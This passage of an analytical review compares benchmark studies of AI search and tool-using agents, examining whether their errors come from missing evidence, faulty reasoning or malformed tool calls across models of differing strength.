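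It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the text itself. When Roh and Han put the same passages into the model's input without making it call the reading tool, they recovered less than half of the gain. Much of the rest may have come from the extra chance to think and search that the agent gets when its answer is rejected.

Roh and Han also labelled the 3,807 wrong answers in the full set of runs. They call an error a "discipline failure" if the agent opened nothing, answered from a search snippet alone, or opened passages that covered less than 80% of the names in the question. A second label applies if the agent read at least one gold passage and still answered wrongly. By one method of matching names, 46.5% of wrong answers had only the first label and 21.4% had only the second. The comparison is biased toward discipline failures because their copy of MuSiQue lacked complete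 labels for gold passages, which limited how often the second label could apply.

A discipline failure, like the unopened pages in the tests by Walters and colleagues, can count as either missing evidence or faulty reasoning. If an agent ignores a gold passage in its search results, a better retriever might not help, but a one-line rule in the harness sometimes does.

### The same questions in a much larger corpus

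BrowseComp-Plus has a corpus built around its questions, which may make the evidence unusually easy to find. In *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) moved the questions to ClimbMix, a corpus of 553 million web documents that NVIDIA released for training language models. They broke each question into separate facts and kept it only if ClimbMix contained support for every one, which left 57 of the 830 questions.

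They then ran three models on those 57 questions in both corpora, using BM25 and the same tools each time.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, original corpus | 49 (86.0%) | 15 (26.3%) | 8 (14.0%) |
| Correct, ClimbMix | 46 (80.7%) | 9 (15.8%) | 7 (12.3%) |
| Correct, no search | 40 (70.2%) | 1 (1.8%) | 0 |
| Evidence recall, original corpus | 84.3% | 24.9% | 19.3% |
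| Evidence recall, ClimbMix | 21.4% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's recall fell by 63 points, but its accuracy fell by only five points, while it made 63% more tool calls. If missing evidence were the main cause of wrong answers, accuracy should have fallen much further.

Most of the puzzle comes from measuring recall in a repetitive corpus. Many web pages state the same facts, so the ClimbMix version has 6,695 labels for 57 questions, or about 117 each, compared with about six in BrowseComp-Plus. Recall of 84.3% in BrowseComp-Plus therefore corresponds to about five documents per question, and recall of 21.4% in ClimbMix to about 25. These figures are rough because recall is averaged over questions, but they suggest that Sol found more relevant documents in ClimbMix than in BrowseComp-Plus.

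An agent needs only one good document for each fact. About a quarter of the facts have more than 40 labelled documents, while 40 of the 347 facts have at most two. Missing the only document for a decisive fact can make the answer wrong while barely lowering recall. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge this and don't expect recall to correlate closely with accuracy.

Unlabelled evidence is a smaller problem. The original labels came mostly from another agent's BM25 searches, which could have missed documents. In an October revision, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues judged further documents that the tested agents had retrieved for 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and this added only about 4% to the labels for those questions. A text filter had excluded most of the candidates, so some evidence is probably still unlabelled, but a very large number of labels would have to be missing to explain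 a 63-point fall.

Memory explains much of why Sol's accuracy held up. Sol answered 40 of the 57 questions correctly without searching. If it got those 40 right every time, searching added nine correct answers in the original corpus and six in ClimbMix, so accuracy could not fall far. These questions also seem unusually familiar, since Sol answered only 46.1% of the full 830 correctly from memory. Requiring every fact to appear in a corpus of training text may have favoured well-known subjects. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma answered only one question correctly from memory and still got nine right in ClimbMix, with a recall of 2.8%.

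The set is also too small to show that Sol's accuracy fell. The difference is three questions, and even if the move had turned three right answers into wrong ones and no wrong answers into right ones, a sign test would give p = 0.25. The fall in recall is far too large to be due to chance, but the number of labels changed so much that the fall is little help in judging how often the agents lacked a fact they needed.

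Recall is a better guide to accuracy when the corpus stays the same. On the ClimbMix version, Vuong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 answered 29 questions correctly with the Tongyi harness and 39 with CORE, while recall rose from 10.8% to 20.4%. Qwen3.8-27B, however, had slightly higher recall with OpenResearcher than with the Tongyi harness but answered six fewer questions correctly.

The October revision tests the cause of the failures more directly. GPT-6.1 Sol searched ClimbMix to answer 423 questions from four datasets and got 34 wrong. When given the labelled documents and no search tools, it answered 32 of those 34 correctly, including all 12 from BrowseComp-Plus. The researchers didn't report how many it would have fixed by trying again, and with the documents supplied, the model also didn't have to choose among candidates. Still, the 94% repair rate is far above the 27% in *Evidence-Inference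 Reconstruction*, although the models, questions and scoring rules all differ.

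## Weaker and stronger models compared, including errors in tool calls

A study has to label several models' failures under the same rule to show how the causes of error change as models improve. The result also depends on whether the study counts each type of error as a share of wrong answers or as a rate per question. The share is the rate divided by the model's overall error rate, so an error type's share can rise while its rate falls, if other errors fall faster.

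*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested seventeen models on 500 questions, which they answered by searching the same PDF documents. Misreading the right page caused 28.8% of all the models' errors, but about 44% of those made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread the right page on only 8.6% of questions, compared with an average of 11.1%. Misreading was a larger share of its errors because it made far fewer errors of other kinds.

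### Searching PDF documents

The benchmark in that study, MADQA, has 800 documents totaling 18,619 pages. The agent uses a keyword search that returns images of the top five pages. It has ten rounds to answer and must cite the pages it relied on. A script sorts each wrong answer by comparing the cited pages with those annotators marked.

| Label | What the agent did | Share of 3,273 errors | Rate per question |
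|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | Cited no page from the right document | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| Navigation failure | Cited the right document but the wrong page | 23.0% | 8.9% |
| Comprehension failure | Cited at least one right page | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Refusal | Gave no answer | 12.6% | 4.8% |

In 59% of the errors, the agent gave an answer without citing a correct page. Refusals are less typical than they appear in the table, because about 241 of the 412 came from GPT-4.1 Nano, the weakest model, which gave no answer on 48.2% of questions.

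Other weak models did answer but often failed to find the right document. GLM-4.6V Flash, with an accuracy of 46.0%, had retrieval failures on 36.0% of questions, which made up about 67% of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an accuracy of 80.6%, had them on 4.0% of questions, or about 21% of its errors. Qwen3-VL 8B was about as accurate as GLM-4.6V Flash but had retrieval failures on only 25.2% of questions.

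Gemini 2.5 Pro had retrieval failures on 21.4% of questions, mostly because it often failed to find the right document after its first search missed it. It found the document later in 56% of these cases, compared with more than 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for GPT-4.1 Nano. The more accurate models also changed their queries more from one search to the next.

The recovery rates are a useful check on the labels, which are based on citations, because an agent could find a document and not cite it. Most agents' first search missed the right document on 250 to 380 of the 500 questions. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's first search missed it within the same range, and its later searches never found it in 44% of those cases, it missed the document on 22–33% of all questions. That is close to the script's citation-based count of 21.4%.

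*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* concludes that the top models have largely solved retrieval and that their remaining difficulty is extracting the answer. That conclusion is too strong even for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comprehension failures are its largest class of errors, but in the remaining errors, about 56% of the total, it cited no correct page or gave no answer.

Some errors labeled as comprehension failures also involve missing evidence, because citing one right page is enough for the label. For example, one question was whether a sodium level was within the normal range. A person using the same search tool found the test result but not the page that listed normal ranges. The script would label this a comprehension failure, although half of the evidence was missing.

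People using the search tool had comprehension failures on 9.4% of questions. When the researchers gave them all the right pages and nothing else, they answered 99.4% correctly, so most of these failures went away. The main results don't include this test for the models. The paper treats the gap of about 18 points between people with the right pages and the best searching model as a retrieval problem, but some of it may come from the model's comprehension failures.

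Equal accuracy doesn't imply the same mix of errors either. People and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 82.2% with the same search tool, but on 107 questions exactly one of them was right. Comprehension failures made up 64% of the people's errors on these questions and 43% of Gemini's. Retrieval failures also made up 43% of Gemini's errors.

### Larger archives

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that built REALM-Retrieve) tested eight models on a harder search task. Its 362 questions draw on eight collections of workplace documents, with 9,664 files in all. In one question, the agent has to compare the growth of a German renewable technology's subsidised output with the growth of investment in it, and work out from other tables which technology is meant. The agents could search, read and calculate only through a command line.

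Five models answered between 40% and 59% of the questions correctly, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three scored 11% or less. Guo, Zhang and colleagues labelled every wrong run and reported each type of error as a share of all 362 questions.

For nearly all the models, the most common errors were skipping a required document, taking the wrong value from the right file, and ignoring a requirement stated in the question. Only the first is clearly a case of missing evidence. Guo, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is locating and applying evidence, not computation. But none of their five labels is for calculation errors, so the labels could hardly have shown that computation was the main difficulty. On one question, for example, some models multiplied a growth factor by 100 without first subtracting one and answered 151% instead of 51%, an error that has to be recorded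 under some other label.

Hallucination, which here covers both invented answers and forgotten findings, affected less than 12% of questions for the five stronger models and about 40% for the three weaker ones. The difference is smaller as a share of wrong answers, because the weaker models got nearly everything wrong. Hallucination affected 41–45% of their errors, compared with up to 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors if that model hallucinated on close to 12% of questions.

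Stronger models don't always run out of time, turns or context less often than weaker ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the weakest models, ran out on 69.6% of questions, but GPT-5.5, the second strongest, also ran out on 24.6%, which is more than half of its wrong answers. The two DeepSeek V4 models, both less accurate than GPT-5.5, ran out on about 1% of questions or fewer. The harness may be partly responsible. On a subset of 104 questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3% in a fuller harness called OpenHands, while Qwen3.5-35B's fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

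The team also used this subset to test how much the size of the search matters. Each agent normally received only the collection that its question came from. When the researchers put all eight collections in one folder without labels, GPT-5.5's correct answers fell from 57 to 40, DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 48 to 39 and Qwen3.5-35B's from 12 to 4. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro shrank from nine questions to one. The questions and the evidence were the same, so the harder search most likely caused the additional errors, and it can evidently make even strong models miss many answers. When the files were still sorted into folders by domain, GPT-5.5 got 59 right.

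### The best models on accounting tasks

Searching is easier in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which has 160 bookkeeping tasks about ten invented companies. Each task needs about seven or eight files, and all the tasks for one company draw on about 73. Accounting experts helped design the error labels, and a language model applied them to 74 low-scoring runs by the three best of the nine models tested.

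| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures labelled | 24 | 28 | 22 |
| Reasoning | 19 (79%) | 21 (75%) | 13 (59%) |
| Gathering information | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Following instructions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Planning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reasoning failure here means that the agent had the correct information available but applied faulty logic or calculation to it. For example, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 of restricted funds. In seven of the 53 reasoning failures, the agent reached a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it.

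Deciding whether an error comes from missing evidence or faulty reasoning is still a matter of judgement. On one task, Muse Spark 1.1 failed to notice that a law firm had expensed $23,500 of contract attorney fees that it should have capitalized. The model had retrieved the bills but never opened the document containing the rule for such costs. It also took a zero balance in the relevant account as a sign that nothing was wrong. Benchek and colleagues labelled this an information-gathering failure, with faulty reasoning as a secondary cause.

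None of the studies compared here sorts errors into exactly three classes for missing information, incorrect intermediate reasoning and wrong tool calls. *APEX-Accounting* comes closest, with a separate class for each, and reasoning accounts for 72% of its labelled failures. But Benchek and colleagues labelled no failures from weaker models, so their counts can't show how errors vary with model strength. Each of the three models they did label had so few runs that the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The counts also don't give an error rate per task, because the team sampled only low-scoring runs.

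### Errors in tool calls

In early tests, wrong tool calls appeared to be a major cause of error. In *ToolQA*, a 2023 benchmark of questions that require outside tools, wrong arguments in tool calls caused nearly half of the errors. By 2025, models differed widely. *ToolComp* tested 16 of them on 485 questions, and accuracy ranged from 12.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 61.8% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The Llama models sometimes called no tool, stopped early or wrote calls in the wrong format. *ToolComp*'s error label "missing information" means that the final answer was incomplete, not that a search failed.

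A tool call can contain wrong arguments because evidence is missing. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that have to fill in a tool call from old conversations, for example when a user says "book that flight" without repeating which one. The researchers told each agent which tool to use, so it only had to get the arguments right. Across seven memory systems, the average F1 score of the arguments rose from 20.4 with a 7-billion-parameter model to 28.9 with a 72-billion-parameter model.

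In a separate comparison, giving the agent the right memories raised F1 to 53.8, from about 30.7 for the best result with a retriever. A larger model therefore seems to be a poor substitute for finding the right memories. Shen and colleagues call retrieval the dominant bottleneck, but F1 with the right memories is still 46 points below a perfect score, twice the 23 points gained by supplying them.

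The broadest comparison of models is in *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for language models to find and call outside tools. In each of the 1,000 tasks, the agent has 6 to 37 tools and needs only a few. In one task, the agent must find the abstract of a paper on advertising and look up the start date of a company's most engaging campaign in the company's own database. An answer passes if it covers at least 75% of the facts on an expert's list.

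Twenty models failed about 6,900 times. A language model assigned each failure one main cause from a list of eleven, and 36.7% of the failures were tool-related. The other 63.3% were "cognitive", such as misunderstanding the task, combining results wrongly or stopping too early. The table shows the number of failures of each kind per 100 tasks for seven of the models, calculated by multiplying each kind's share of a model's failures by that model's failure rate.

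| Model | Pass rate | Tool-related share of failures | Tool-related, per 100 tasks | No tool call, per 100 tasks | Malformed call, per 100 tasks | Cognitive, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 27.1% | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 34.6% | 7.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 33.2% | 8.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 23.9% | 7.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 22.4 |
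| GPT-5.1 | 50.1% | 50.4% | 25.1 | 11.4 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 57.6% | 32.0 | 22.3 | 2.2 | 23.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 46.7% | 27.9 | 15.4 | 3.4 | 31.9 |

Stronger models had fewer cognitive and tool-related failures. Tool-related failures fell faster, from 25–32 per 100 tasks for the three weakest models to 5–8 for the strongest, so cognitive failures made up a larger share of the total.

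Malformed calls, which include wrong argument values, cause failures at similar rates in weaker and stronger models. They caused between about 1 and 3.5 failures per 100 tasks for each of the twenty models. Much of the difference in tool-related failures comes from tasks in which the model never called a tool. In 40.1% of its failures, o3 Pro answered without calling one, although the tasks required outside information. Its settings may have contributed, since it and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with default reasoning settings, while most of the other models ran with high or maximum ones.

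Bandi and colleagues' 63.3% figure for cognitive failures includes early termination (18.7% of all failures), and an agent that stops early has usually not collected everything it needs. The figure therefore doesn't show that the models had the evidence in most of their failures. Early termination and tool-related failures together make up 55.4% of the total. If the agent lacked a needed fact in all of these, missing evidence would account for more than half of the failures, even with the labels unchanged.

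Bandi and colleagues also see a change in the newest models, which they say continue to the end of the task but combine or report the evidence wrongly. Early termination fell from 12.2 per 100 tasks for GPT-5.4 to 0.9 for GPT-5.5, while faulty synthesis (combining correct tool results wrongly) rose from 3.3 to 4.9. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7, early termination fell from 8.4 to 0.8 and faulty synthesis rose from 2.0 to 5.2. Here both the number and the share of reasoning errors rose. The accuracy formula predicts such a rise in number when agents find complete evidence more often.

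However, the labelling may also have changed. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 come from three different companies but have almost the same mix of failures. Early termination makes up 3.6–3.8% of their failures, compared with at least 11% for each of the other 17 models. They also have the three lowest shares of wrong tool choices and the three highest shares of malformed calls, faulty synthesis and logical errors. Three companies could have made the same improvement at about the same time, but the pattern would also appear if the labelling model had processed these three in a separate batch with different instructions. Relabelling a sample of failures from the older models would show which explanation is right.

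The *APEX-Accounting* results also suggest that tool calls are a minor problem for the best models. None of the 74 labelled failures was a tool-use failure. Benchek and colleagues ran eight models in a second harness that checks tool arguments before running a call, blocks repeated calls and lets the agent delegate work. This harness raised the average score by just 1.2 points, and only Grok-4.5 clearly gained, by 7.5 points.

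### Which changes depend on the task

Weaker models more often fail before they have gathered much evidence. In different tests, GPT-4.1 Nano refused to answer, o3 Pro called no tools, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used up its budget. This tendency has exceptions, since GPT-5.5 also often ran out of budget on the workplace archives. Malformed tool calls are a small problem for recent models of any strength, at least on *MCP-Atlas*.

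The difficulty of the search largely determines whether reasoning becomes the main cause of error in strong models. Reasoning is the main cause on the accounting tasks, where each company has few files. In the six-agent study on BrowseComp-Plus, with a corpus of about 100,000 documents, GLM 5.1 was the most accurate agent but still found no gold document in more than half of its failures. A-RAG's failures seem to shift toward reasoning when it uses GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-4o-mini, but two teams labelled the failures under different rules.

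The test with the pooled *AGORA* collections is the best evidence that search difficulty matters separately from model strength, because the models and questions stayed the same. Guo, Zhang and colleagues don't report how the error labels changed when they pooled the files. Labelling those runs would show whether the extra failures came mostly from skipped documents, as the fall in accuracy suggests.
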